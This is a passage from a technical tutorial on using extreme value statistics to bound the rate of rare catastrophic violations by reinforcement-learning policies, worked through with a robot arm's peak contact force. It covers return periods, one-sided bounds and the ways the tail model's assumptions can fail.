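The standard error is larger than the estimate. An approximate 95% interval, 0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.11, extends from −0.12 to 0.32, so the tail could have a ceiling, be exponential or be heavy. The moment estimator is no more precise in large samples, so the arm's estimate of 0.1 is at least this uncertain. Belzile and Davison add that maximum-likelihood estimates can have a large bias in small samples, where the normal approximation behind such intervals may also be poor.

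The two ends of the interval for ξ imply very different extreme forces, even with the mean excess held at 13.33 N. With ξ = −0.12, σ is 14.9 N and the force can never exceed about 164 N. With ξ = 0.32, σ is 9.1 N, the force has no upper limit, and about one exceedance in 180 is above 160 N.

Running more episodes would reduce the standard error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many exceedances. If ξ is 0.1, the evaluator needs about 465 exceedances before an interval centred on that value excludes zero. At the arm's rate of 100 per 2,000 episodes, that means about 9,300 episodes. Lowering the threshold could yield 465 exceedances from the existing data, but the model would then have to fit the top 23% of episodes, many of which may be ordinary grips.

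## Turning the fit into a return period and an upper bound

Suppose the evaluator decided before testing that a peak contact force above 160 N would count as a catastrophic violation for the robot arm. The highest force in 2,000 episodes was 112 N, so the event never occurred. The fitted tail still gives it a probability, but an estimate this far beyond the data is of little use without an upper bound.

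### The probability of passing a level

An episode can pass level x only if it also passes the threshold u. The probability of passing x is therefore the probability of an exceedance, p_u, times the share of exceedances that go on to pass x:

P(X > x) = p_u × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, the probability is zero from the ceiling, u − σ/ξ, upwards. The natural estimate of p_u is the number of exceedances divided by the number of episodes, which for the arm is 100/2,000 = 0.05. With ξ = 0.1, σ = 12 N and u = 40 N,

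P(X > 160) = 0.05 × (1 + 0.1 × 120/12)^(−10) = 0.05 × 2^(−10) = 0.000049.

The return period is the reciprocal, about 20,500 episodes.

Setting the probability equal to 1/T and solving for x gives the return level, the force that the arm exceeds on average once in T episodes:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(p_u T)^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(p_u T) if ξ = 0.

The formula applies when T is longer than the average wait for an exceedance, here 20 episodes. It gives 110 N for 2,000 episodes, close to the observed maximum, and 159 N for 20,000.

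The same fit gives CVaR. For a tail fraction α smaller than p_u, and ξ below 1,

CVaR at level α = u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 + ((p_u/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Davar and colleagues, like Pérez Mendoza and Godin, use α for the complement, so their 0.99 is level 0.01 here. At that level, the arm's CVaR is about 77 N. The plain average of the 20 worst episodes estimates the same quantity, so the model adds little. At level 0.0001, however, the worst fraction of 2,000 episodes is only a fifth of one episode, so the plain average is just the maximum, 112 N, while the fitted tail gives 168 N. Davar and colleagues turned to tail models because of this shortage of data, but the 168 N estimate is only as reliable as the extrapolation used to produce it.

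### Why σ has to move with ξ

The 95% interval for the arm's ξ runs from −0.12 to 0.32. If σ stays at 12 N, raising ξ to 0.3 cuts the return period to about 2,000 episodes. Lowering ξ to −0.1 puts the upper bound at exactly 160 N, which makes the event impossible.

Both figures exaggerate the effect of ξ because they hold σ at 12 N, while a heavier tail needs a smaller σ to match the same excesses. A tail with σ = 12 N and ξ = 0.3 has a mean excess of 17.1 N, but the observed mean is 13.3 N with a standard error of 1.5 N. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimates of σ and ξ have a correlation of −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), which is −0.67 for the arm. The next table compares the return periods with σ fixed and with σ adjusted to keep the mean excess at 13.3 N.

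| ξ | Return period with σ = 12 N | Adjusted σ | Return period with adjusted σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Infinite | 14.7 N | About 500 million episodes |
| 0.1 | 20,500 episodes | 12 N | 20,500 episodes |
| 0.3 | 2,000 episodes | 9.3 N | 3,900 episodes |

The adjustment nearly doubles the return period for the heavy tail and makes the event possible again for the light one. The return periods still span an enormous range, and an interval for ξ alone is not enough to determine which of them the data support.

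### Finding a one-sided bound

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the rate of violations, which is the same as a lower bound on the return period. There are four common ways to calculate the upper bound.

#### The delta method

The delta method treats the estimated probability as a linear function of p_u, ξ and σ near their estimates, and combines their variances and covariances into a standard error. For the arm, the standard error is 0.000084, larger than the estimate of 0.000049, so a conventional 95% interval would include negative probabilities. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.000049 + 1.645 × 0.000084 = 0.000187, or a return period of at least 5,400 episodes.

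If the evaluator applies the same method to the logarithm of the probability, the bound falls to 1,200 episodes. The data and the model have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of scale.

Delta intervals can also contradict each other. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns that the lower limit for a long return period can fall below the limit for a shorter one. This happens with the arm, where the lower limit is 82 N for the 2,000-episode return level but 79 N for the 20,500-episode level. The method fails if the fitted tail has a ceiling below 160 N. The estimated probability is then zero and stays zero under small changes in the parameters, so both ends of the interval are zero.

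The delta method can mislead when exceedances are few or ξ is close to zero, according to *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026), which uses it with more than 20,000 exceedances. The arm has only 100 exceedances, and its ξ is close to zero.

#### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood asks how short the return period could be before the model fits the data noticeably worse:

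1. Choose a candidate return period T for forces above 160 N.
2. Consider only the pairs of ξ and σ that produce it. For each ξ, the matching scale is σ = ξ(x − u)/[(p_u T)^ξ − 1].
3. Find the pair with the highest likelihood, and record how far its log-likelihood is below the unrestricted maximum.
4. Repeat with shorter return periods until the drop reaches 1.645²/2 = 1.35. That T is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

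A two-sided 95% interval uses a drop of 1.92 instead. The next table shows the search applied to the arm. We assume that the arm's 100 excesses are spread out as the fitted model predicts, and we treat p_u as known because its uncertainty is small by comparison.

| Candidate return period | Best ξ | Best σ | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,500 episodes | 0.10 | 12.0 N | 0 |
| 10,000 episodes | 0.15 | 11.6 N | 0.1 |
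| 5,000 episodes | 0.21 | 11.3 N | 0.5 |
| 2,400 episodes | 0.30 | 11.0 N | 1.4 |
| 1,000 episodes | 0.47 | 10.6 N | 3.6 |

The bound is about 2,400 episodes, less than an eighth of the estimate of 20,500. After 2,000 episodes without a catastrophe, counting alone gives a bound of 670, so the tail model improves the bound by a factor of about 3.6. Comparing 670 with the estimate instead of the bound would overstate the improvement as a factor of 30. The gain is still substantial, since reaching the same bound by counting would take about 7,300 episodes without a catastrophe.

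Unlike the delta method, profile likelihood gives the same answer for the probability, its logarithm or the return period. It also gives consistent answers for forces. For example, 160 N is the 95% upper limit for the level that the arm exceeds once in 2,400 episodes. The intervals can be asymmetric. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) uses the method to estimate an upper limit to human lifespan from Italian records of people aged 105 and over. With a threshold of 106.5 years, the estimate was 138 years and the 95% interval ran from 125 to 300. If a fit puts a ceiling just below the catastrophic level, that ceiling is likely to be similarly uncertain.

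#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap recalculates P(X > 160) on resampled data. To include uncertainty about the threshold, the evaluator resamples all 2,000 episodes and chooses the threshold again each time, as Murphy and colleagues do. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the 95th percentile of these probabilities is the upper bound. Resampling only the 100 excesses would treat both the threshold and p_u as known. For the arm, many resamples would give a probability of zero because their fitted tails end below 160 N. These zeros do not affect the percentile, but the return periods cannot be averaged because some would be infinite.

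*Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* reports that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should. One likely reason is that each resample contains only forces that have already occurred. A parametric bootstrap avoids this by simulating new excesses from the fitted model, but any error in that model carries over to the intervals. *Applications of threshold models and the weighted bootstrap for Hungarian precipitation data* (2013) combines a bootstrap with profile likelihood. The combined intervals are usually wider than ordinary profile intervals and performed better on the paper's rainfall data.

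#### Bayesian fitting

In a Bayesian analysis of the tail, the prior covers p_u, ξ and σ, and the data are the number and sizes of the exceedances. Each draw from the posterior gives a value of P(X > 160), and the 95th percentile of those values is an upper bound.

Averaging the values instead gives the predictive probability, which is the chance of a catastrophe in the next episode after allowing for uncertainty about the parameters. It is usually higher than the probability at the best estimate. If the posterior gave equal weight to the three adjusted tails in the table above, the average would be about one in 9,800, compared with one in 20,500 for the middle tail. The heavy tail contributes most of the average, and the light tail can't offset this because its probability can't go below zero.

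Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, tested several priors by simulating datasets of 500 observations and predicting future maxima. Predictions from the maximum-likelihood estimate alone were too narrow, so large maxima occurred more often than predicted. Predictions that averaged over the posterior did much better. Northrop et al. recommend a prior proportional to (1/σ)e^(−0.6(ξ + 1)) for ξ ≥ −1, as a reasonable compromise between priors that predicted large values too often and those that predicted them too rarely.

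With few exceedances, a vague prior leaves too much weight on very heavy tails. For 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, a threshold that left about 80 exceedances gave a median of 56.7 metres for the highest significant wave height in 10,000 years. The highest ever measured in any ocean is 20.63 metres. Northrop and colleagues suggest adding prior information about ξ in such cases, but caution against simply assuming that ξ is negative, as some engineers do because waves must have a physical limit. That assumption can make rare events look too small. A robot's motors also limit its force, but knowing that the limit is 300 N would help little in estimating how often the force passes 160 N.

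### Coverage with few exceedances

In Belzile and Davison's simulations, each dataset had 1,800 observations, and the goal was to estimate the level exceeded once in 9,000 observations. A 95% upper limit should fall below the true level in 5% of datasets. The table shows how often it did when the excesses followed a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.1.

| Method | 20 exceedances | 60 exceedances |
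|---|---|---|
| Delta method on a logarithmic scale | 29% | 21.5% |
| Profile likelihood | 6% | 9.5% |
| Modified profile likelihood | 0.5% | 5.5% |

The delta limit was too low four to six times as often as intended. Without the logarithm, its error rate was around 30% in all of the paper's threshold scenarios, and the paper advises against using it for these risk measures at all.

Profile likelihood was much better but still tended to underestimate the risk. Its error rate was 12.5% for 60 exceedances from a Student's t distribution, where the generalized Pareto model is only approximate. This is partly because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate ξ in small samples, and its tendency to overestimate σ only partly compensates. A lower bound on the return period has the same error rate as the matching upper limit on the return level, so the arm's bound of 2,400 episodes may be wrong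 somewhat more than 5% of the time.

The modified method corrects the profile likelihood for small samples. R is the square root of twice the drop in log-likelihood, signed by whether the candidate value is below or above the estimate. The method replaces R with R + ln(Q/R)/R, where Q accounts for the parameters not of direct interest. With 60 exceedances, this brought the error rate close to 5% and widened the intervals by about a quarter. With 20, it nearly doubled their width and made them too conservative. Belzile and Davison recommend it for samples larger than about 50.

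Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) were less critical of the delta method in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, partly because they ran a different test. They wanted a level that a new observation would stay below with very high probability, such as 99.999%, and used a matching confidence level for the quantile. With 50 to 500 exceedances, delta and bootstrap limits usually met the target but fell slightly short at the most extreme levels. Using the best estimate without an interval was often inadequate. Profile likelihood met the target in every scenario when the underlying prediction model was correct.

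It was also the hardest to compute. In the most demanding case, with 50 exceedances, the search for the upper limit had numerical problems in 85% of repetitions because the likelihood became almost flat. This happened in at most 2% of repetitions with about 160 exceedances and in none with 500. Pasche and colleagues suggest changing the threshold slightly and, if that fails, using the bootstrap. An evaluator who does either should report it.

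### The extrapolation ratio

The extrapolation ratio is the target return period divided by the number of episodes run. For the arm's 160 N level, it is about 10. The next table gives profile likelihood results for four levels, again assuming that the excesses match the fitted model.

| Extrapolation ratio | Estimated return period | Return level | 95% lower bound on return period | Estimate divided by bound |
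|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 episodes | 110 N | 680 episodes | 3 |
| 10 | 20,000 episodes | 159 N | 2,400 episodes | 8 |
| 100 | 200,000 episodes | 221 N | 7,200 episodes | 28 |
| 1,000 | 2 million episodes | 300 N | 19,000 episodes | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the ratio roughly triples the gap between the estimate and the bound. If the acceptable rate is one violation in 20,000 episodes, the arm's evaluation can support a claim to meet that rate only for forces of about 300 N or more, even though the estimate for 160 N appears to meet it.

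These bounds include only sampling error. Bias also grows with the ratio, because small errors in shape accumulate further into the tail. *Effects of Stochastic Parametrization on Extreme Value Statistics* (2019) notes that return periods for levels higher than any observed are generally biased. Climate researchers often prefer low ratios. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* calls it "not quite safe" to use n annual maxima for return periods longer than n years. Limiting the ratio to 1 in this way would rule out any claim about forces much above 110 N for the arm. That seems too strict for a one-sided bound, which already widens with the ratio, but the concern is a good reason not to quote the estimate without its bound.

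A large extrapolation can fail badly, as it did for the rainfall that caused the Vargas disaster in Venezuela in December 1999. Belzile and Davison recount that a model fitted to annual maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of about 18 million years. The daily records, kept at an airport, began in 1961, so the extrapolation ratio was in the hundreds of thousands. More sophisticated models later gave much more plausible estimates.

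Assuming a value for ξ makes a long extrapolation look more certain than it is. The main method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the tail probability at the ten highest scores, which amounts to setting ξ to zero. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the error in such a forecast comes partly from random noise, which remains even if the tail is exactly exponential, and partly from the tail's curvature. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the curvature makes the forecast too low. Setting ξ to zero for the arm would raise the estimated return period from 20,500 to 162,000 episodes. Its 95% lower bound would be about 40,000 episodes, almost twice the estimate with ξ left free, although the data can't rule out a ξ of 0.1 or even 0.3.

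### Comparing two policies

Suppose a second policy for the arm, B, also exceeds 40 N in 100 of 2,000 episodes. Its mean excess is 8.9 N, compared with 13.3 N for the first policy, A, and its fitted tail has ξ = 0.1 and σ = 8 N. B's estimated return period for 160 N is about 191,000 episodes, so it appears nine times safer than A.

To test the difference, the evaluator can fit both policies together, with their return periods for 160 N constrained to be equal, and see how far the log-likelihood drops from that of the separate fits. If the policies' episodes are independent, a drop of more than 1.92 would be evidence of a difference at the 5% level. If the excesses match the fitted models, the best shared return period is around 60,000 episodes and the drop is about 0.2, so the ninefold difference could easily be sampling error. If the estimates stayed the same, it would take roughly 17,000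 episodes per policy to show a difference at the 5% level.

The evaluation shows that B's exceedances are milder on average, with a mean excess 4.4 N lower, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. It is still unclear whether B also crushes objects less often.

The ranking of two policies can also reverse as severity rises. A third policy, C, exceeds 40 N in only 2% of episodes but has ξ = 0.3 and σ = 12 N. It exceeds 60 N less often than A does, but exceeds levels above about 96 N more often. At 160 N, its estimated return period is 5,100 episodes, a quarter of A's. Ranking policies by their number of exceedances would favour C, so the comparison should use the catastrophic level fixed beforehand.

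*Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) shows a similar problem in comparing return levels under two climates. Runs of 1,000 years gave fairly accurate estimates of the change. Estimates of the change in the 20-year return level from 20-year segments of those runs had large sampling error, even though the extrapolation ratio was only 1, and one pair of segments gave an especially unreliable result.

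If both policies faced the same starting layouts, their results are not independent, since a difficult layout may produce high forces under both. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling layouts, keeping both policies' results for each layout together, and calculating the ratio of the two rates in each resample. Checking whether the policies' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because they can overlap even when the difference is significant.

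### Reporting the result

A return period on its own hides most of what a reader needs to judge it. The report should include:

- the policy version, the test conditions and the number of episodes, including how the evaluators decided when to stop;
- the severity score, the catastrophic level and when the evaluators fixed it;
- the number of catastrophic violations and the highest score observed;
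- the threshold, how the evaluators chose it and the number of exceedances;
- ξ and σ with their standard errors;
- the estimated return period and its one-sided bound, with the confidence level and method;
- the extrapolation ratio and the bound from counting alone;
- the main assumptions, and any uncertainty that the bound leaves out.

The stopping rule matters because an evaluation that ends after a shocking episode is more likely to include an unusually severe one. Belzile and Davison found that accounting for such a rule greatly changed the risk estimates for the Vargas rainfall.

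For the arm, a complete statement could read:

> The final checkpoint of policy A has a return period of at least 2,400 episodes for peak contact forces above 160 N (one-sided 95% bound, profile likelihood). The best estimate is 20,500 episodes, an extrapolation ratio of about 10. The evaluators ran 2,000 independent episodes with new starting layouts and sampled actions, having fixed the number of episodes and the 160 N level in advance. The highest force was 112 N. The estimate uses a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the 100 episodes above 40 N, with ξ = 0.10 (standard error 0.11) and σ = 12 N (standard error 1.8 N). The ForwardStop procedure selected the 40 N threshold, and the bound does not include uncertainty about that choice. Without a tail model, the count of zero violations gives a lower bound of 670 episodes. The results apply only to this checkpoint and these test conditions,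 and the tail estimate assumes that forces above 160 N have the same causes as those between 40 and 112 N.

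## When policy data break the assumptions of the tail model

Peak contact force suits a tail model well because it varies continuously, each episode gives one value, and the arm's 2,000 episodes began from new layouts. Most studies of safe reinforcement learning instead record episodic cost, which is often zero, usually a whole number, and capped by the time limit. Episodes may also share layouts or miss a rare condition, and the policy may change after the test. Some of these problems can be detected from the data, but a missed condition cannot.

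### Zeros, whole numbers and caps

Suppose 92% of a policy's episodes have no unsafe steps and so get a severity score of zero. The rule of thumb that takes the top 10% of episodes as the tail then puts the threshold at zero, and the tail includes every episode with even one unsafe step. A generalized Pareto distribution gives no probability to any single value, so it cannot describe the many zeros, but it doesn't need to, because they affect the estimate only by lowering p_u, the share of episodes above the threshold. The remedy is to set the threshold well above zero, provided that enough episodes remain above it. If the policy ran for 2,000 episodes, 160 have scores above zero, and keeping the worse half of them leaves 80. If too few remain, the evaluator needs a severity score that also varies among the episodes with no unsafe steps.

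Whole numbers cause trouble because they produce ties, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, replace the generalized Pareto distribution G with a discrete version. For scores at or above a whole-number threshold, the probability that the excess equals k is

G(k + 1) − G(k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

They tested it on a distribution with ξ = 0.5. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 8,000 values, rounded them down and estimated the probability of an event that occurs once in 10,000 draws. About 700 values per repetition reached the threshold.

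| Model and data | Average estimate per 10,000 draws | Average ξ | 90% intervals that contained the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous model, values before rounding | 1.0 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Discrete model, rounded values | 1.0 | 0.49 | 86% |
| Continuous model, rounded values shifted by one half | 0.4 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Continuous model, rounded values unshifted | 79 | 8.27 | 83% |

In the last row, many excesses are exactly zero, so the likelihood rises as the model concentrates its probability near zero. The warning signs are a σ close to zero and an implausibly large ξ. The intervals usually contained the true probability, but only because they were extremely wide. This fit also had a higher likelihood than the shifted one, so comparing likelihoods would not have revealed the problem.

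Rounding matters less when σ is large compared with one unit. The unshifted continuous model's probability for a given count is off by a fraction of about (1 + ξ)/(2σ), according to an approximation in the same paper. With ξ = 0.1 and σ = 50, the error is about 1%. An evaluator can therefore usually ignore rounding when excess costs are in the dozens or hundreds, but not when the score is the number of separate collisions. The discrete and shifted models gave almost the same ξ (0.27 and 0.26) for tornado counts in large American outbreaks, where σ was about 5 or more.

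Ties also complicate the choice of threshold, since raising it by one unit can remove hundreds of episodes. *New flexible versions of extended generalized Pareto model for count data* (2024) instead models the entire range of counts, with versions that allow extra zeros. This avoids a sharp threshold, but ordinary episodes then influence the estimated tail.

A time limit creates another pile of episodes at the maximum cost, because a binary cost summed over 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000 per channel (type of violation recorded). The usual sign is several episodes tied at the maximum, often with a clearly negative ξ.

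The remedy depends on whether deployed episodes have the same time limit. If they do, the cap on cost also applies in deployment, and the evaluator should count the episodes that reach it. Four such episodes in 2,000 would give a 95% upper bound of 0.46% on their rate. If the system will instead keep running, the limit has cut off a violation in progress, and 1,000 is only a lower bound on the episode's cost. The likelihood should then use the probability of a cost of at least 1,000, a correction known as censoring. Hitz and colleagues used it for American birth records that combine quintuplets and larger births in one category.

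Ending an episode at the first collision causes the opposite problem, because the worst crash can then have one of the lowest costs. No tail model can correct that ranking, so the evaluator needs a different severity score.

### SteinGate's comparison with a safe reference

Chemingui and colleagues avoid fitting a tail during training because of these irregularities. Termination rules and clipping concentrate probability at zero cost and at the violation limit. Every policy update changes the distribution, and each update may be based on only a few episodes. Their method, SteinGate, instead compares the observed costs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour.

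It first divides each episode's cost C by the budget d and clips the result at 1:

clipped cost = min(C/d, 1).

The reference consists of an acceptable share of episodes at 0, an acceptable share at 1 and a smooth curve in between. By default the curve is a beta distribution that favours low costs. The method then calculates

certificate = risk under the reference + λ × discrepancy,

where λ is a weight that controls caution. The discrepancy has three parts: any shortfall of zero-cost episodes, any excess of violations, and a measure of how far the costs in between depart from the curve. Suppose the reference expects at least 30% of episodes at zero and at most 1% over budget, and a policy has 25% and 4%. The first two parts are then 0.05 and 0.03. Extra safe episodes or missing violations add nothing.

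For the costs in between, the method uses a Stein discrepancy. Stein's identity is an equation that holds on average for samples from the reference curve, and the discrepancy measures how badly the policy's costs violate it. The calculation needs only the slope of the logarithm of the reference density, so the method never has to fit the policy's own cost distribution. If the certificate is within the permitted risk, the next update improves reward; otherwise, it only reduces cost.

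Clipping discards the size of any overrun. With a budget of 25, episodes that cost 26 and 1,000 both become 1. Two policies can receive the same certificate even if one exceeds the budget by one unit and the other commits a violation at every step. Chemingui and colleagues intend this, since they treat every overrun as equally catastrophic. Clipping is reasonable if crossing the budget is the catastrophe, but clipped costs cannot be used to estimate how often cost exceeds 500.

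The certificate is also too imprecise for very rare events. For 2,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the paper's formula allows a sampling error of at least 0.07, whereas observing no violations in those episodes gives an upper bound of 0.0015 on the violation rate. A rough signal can be enough during training, where the method adjusted policies using as few as eight episodes at a time. The case against tail fitting is much weaker for a finished policy, because the evaluator can choose a better score, run thousands of episodes and place the threshold between the two piles.

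### Clusters within an episode

Unsafe steps often come in unbroken runs, which Eckel and colleagues designed their consecutive-cost measure to capture. Suppose an evaluator fits the arm's tail to individual steps. In the 100 episodes where the force exceeds 40 N, it stays above that level for 15 steps on average, so the data now contain 1,500 exceedances. The standard error of ξ appears to fall from 0.11 to 1.1/√1,500, or 0.03. This understates the uncertainty, because 15 readings from one squeeze are not independent and provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than 15.

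Keeping only the maximum from each episode solves this. It discards any second incident in the same episode, which is harmless if we only need to know whether an episode contains a catastrophe. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) similarly keeps only the smallest time to collision in each interaction window for traffic on Miami's Biscayne Boulevard.

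A robot that runs for weeks has no natural episodes, so the evaluator has to group exceedances into incidents, a step called declustering. Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, describe a common procedure:

1. Choose a threshold and a run length, based on how long an incident usually lasts.
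2. Put two neighbouring exceedances in the same cluster if the number of readings below the threshold between them is less than the run length.
3. Keep the largest value in each cluster, and fit the tail to these maxima.

With a threshold of 40 N and a run length of 3, the readings 38, 45, 52, 39, 44, 36, 35, 31, 47 and 30 contain two clusters. Only one reading below the threshold separates 52 from 44, so 45, 52 and 44 belong to the same cluster. Three readings below the threshold separate 44 from 47, so 47 starts a new cluster. The fit uses the highest reading from each cluster, 52 and 47.

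The extremal index, θ, measures the strength of clustering. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes it as the reciprocal of the average cluster size in the limit of increasingly high thresholds. It is 1 if extremes occur singly. In Healy and colleagues' simulated rainfall, clusters averaged 1.686 days, so θ was about 0.59. If a share p of readings exceeds some high level, then

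P(no reading above the level in N steps) ≈ (1 − p)^(θN).

Suppose one step in 100,000 exceeds the level. If those steps occurred singly, about 1% of 1,000-step stretches would contain one. If they occurred in clusters of 15, the extremal index θ would be 1/15 and that share would fall to about 0.07%.

Measuring θ at a moderate threshold and using it at a catastrophic one is risky. Healy and colleagues point out that in environmental data, clusters tend to shrink as events become more extreme. If forces above 40 N last 15 steps but forces above 160 N last only one, using θ = 1/15 makes the estimated incident rate at 160 N fifteen times too low. Fitting the cluster maxima directly gives the incident rate without using θ.

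*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) describes checking the result by estimating the extremal index again after declustering. The index should then be close to 1, as it often is for climate data. The evaluator can also repeat the analysis with other run lengths. If the return period changes a lot, the result depends heavily on how an incident is defined.

### Shared layouts and seeds

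Taking one maximum per episode does not make the episodes independent. Suppose the arm's 2,000 episodes consist of 20 attempts at each of 100 layouts. If the layout alone determines whether the arm fails, there are only 100 independent trials. If the arm never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 3%, rather than the 0.15% that 2,000 independent episodes would give. For real policies, the bound usually falls between these two values.

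The evaluator can check whether repeated layouts affect the results by counting how many layouts produced the exceedances. If each episode had an independent 5% chance of exceeding 40 N, the 100 or so exceedances should come from about 64 different layouts. If they come from only 12, exceedances depend strongly on the layout. The best remedy is to use a new layout for every episode. If the data already exist, the evaluator can resample entire layouts, as in the comparison of two policies, keeping all 20 attempts at each layout together. Resampling individual episodes would give bounds that are too narrow.

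Random seeds can create the same problem by accident. The example in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* includes an optional line that resets the environment with seed 0. Running that line before every episode would produce the same starting conditions. If the policy takes its average action and the simulator adds no other randomness, all 2,000 episodes would be identical. Identical costs, or costs that repeat in the same order, are a sign of duplication. Parallel simulators that all start from the same seed also produce duplicates. Recording a distinct seed for every episode makes both mistakes easy to find.

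### A failure missing from the sample

Suppose the arm's force sensor freezes in one episode in 5,000, and the arm then squeezes with 250 N. The probability that 2,000 episodes contain no freeze is

(1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 = 67%.

In two evaluations out of three, the data therefore look exactly as they would if the sensor never froze. A quantile plot, a goodness-of-fit test and a refit with a different threshold all use the same ordinary contacts, so none of them can reveal the problem.

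The arm's fitted tail gave a return period of 200,000 episodes for forces above 221 N, with a 95% lower bound of 7,200. With the freezes included, the true return period is about 4,900, which is below the bound. For forces above 160 N, the true return period is about 4,000, so the lower bound of 2,400 holds, but only because it happened to be low enough. Schwarzer and Niekum include such missing inputs as a separate term in their analysis of forecast error, and this term always makes the worst-case forecast too low.

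No method can avoid this problem without making an assumption. Suppose one policy never fails and a second is identical except that it fails in a fraction ε of episodes. The chance that n episodes of the second policy contain no failure is (1 − ε)^n, and in that case nothing in the data distinguishes the two policies.

Now suppose some method reports an upper bound below ε in a share π of evaluations of the safe policy. For the second policy, it reports the same false bound in at least π(1 − ε)^n of evaluations. A valid 95% method can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so

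π ≤ 0.05/(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 1/5,000 and n = 2,000, π is at most 7.5%, so any method that works for every possible distribution will fail to establish a return period above 5,000 in at least 92.5% of evaluations, even when the policy is perfectly safe. This restriction disappears only when ε rises to about 3/n, a bound that counting violations can already establish.

The arm's improvement from 670 episodes to 2,400 thus depends on the assumption that the tail continues smoothly beyond the observed forces, with no separate group of failures further out. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the sample, for instance from knowledge of how the arm generates force or a search for hidden failures.

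In the remaining third of evaluations, at least one freeze occurs. A single freeze would appear as a force of 250 N, far above the next highest force of 112 N. Including it in the fit would raise the moment estimate of ξ from 0.10 to 0.31, although ordinary contacts had not changed. Dropping it as an outlier would be worse, because it is the failure the test was meant to find. Once the evaluator has traced the cause, it is better to count freezes separately and fit the tail to the other episodes. One freeze in 2,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.24% on the freeze rate, and the total violation rate is the freeze rate plus the rate estimated from the tail.

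### Testing by condition and modelling covariates

If the evaluator knows about a rare condition, there is no need to wait for it. The overall rate is

P(catastrophe) = the sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(catastrophe, given the condition).

Suppose engineers give the arm a backup sensor, then run 300 episodes with the main sensor deliberately frozen and see no catastrophe. The catastrophe rate in that condition is at most 1.2% with 97.5% confidence. Since freezes occur in one episode in 5,000, they contribute at most about one catastrophe per 410,000 episodes. Ordinary testing would take about 1.5 million episodes to encounter 300 freezes. Adding the bound on the freeze contribution to a separate 97.5% bound for normal operation gives a bound on the total rate that holds with 95% confidence.

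The calculation needs a reliable estimate of how often the condition occurs. If sensors freeze in one episode in 500 rather than one in 5,000, the contribution is ten times as large. The total should include the uncertainty in that frequency.

Some conditions, such as the weight of the object, vary by degree. The tail's parameters can depend on such a condition through a covariate, which is a recorded feature of each episode. Healy and colleagues gave each month its own threshold. For two of their three problems, they also gave each month its own σ but used the same ξ for all months. In *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026) let σ vary with the weather in a discrete tail model for fault counts. They kept ξ constant because letting both parameters vary would require many more exceedances.

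This can be useful for the arm. Suppose half of its objects are light and half are heavy, and the force exceeds 40 N in 5% of episodes for each group. Both groups have ξ = 0.05, with σ = 9.5 N for light objects and 15.8 N for heavy ones. The combined excesses have the same mean and variance as the arm's original excesses.

| Workload | Return period for forces above 160 N |
|---|---|
| Half light, half heavy | About 23,000 episodes |
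| Only light objects | About 330,000 episodes |
| Only heavy objects | About 12,000 episodes |

For the mixed workload, the result is close to the 20,500 episodes from the single fit, so ignoring weight made little difference. But if the arm moves to a warehouse with only heavy objects, that figure is too optimistic by a factor of about 1.7. Unlike the single fit, the model with weight as a covariate can be adjusted to the new workload.

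Fitting each group separately would leave only 50 exceedances per group and a standard error of about 0.15 for each ξ. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each group its own parameters but uses data from the other groups to help estimate those of sparse groups. Anis and colleagues used it for 28 road sites. For encounters between vehicles, it improved a complexity-penalised measure of fit by up to 7.5% over models with the same parameters at every site.

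Stratifying and adding covariates cannot account for a condition that nobody recorded or thought of. A covariate model can also only extrapolate beyond the range of its data. If the heaviest test object weighed 5 kilograms, a smooth formula will produce a return period for 20 kilograms, but that estimate will not account for the gripper starting to slip at 12.

### When the policy, the environment or people change

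A return period describes one policy under one set of conditions. The table lists what happens to it after common changes.

| Change | Claims that lapse | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the policy | All violation counts, tail parameters and return periods | The event definition, the severity score and the test plan |
| A new mix of tested conditions | The overall rate | The rate for each condition, with new weights |
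| A condition outside the test | The overall rate and any claim about that condition | Rates for the tested conditions |
| People behave differently around the system | Every rate that depends on their behaviour | Rates for situations without people, if recorded separately |

Retraining can change rare behaviour without changing the average much, so a similar mean cost before and after an update does not justify keeping the old tail estimate.

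An estimate of the violation rate can become too low when people grow less careful around a policy that seems safe. If a robot arm seldom bumps anyone, workers may begin to reach across its path, making dangerous contacts more common. The original test did not include this behaviour, so reweighting its episodes cannot account for it. A staged deployment with continued measurement can at least show whether it is happening.

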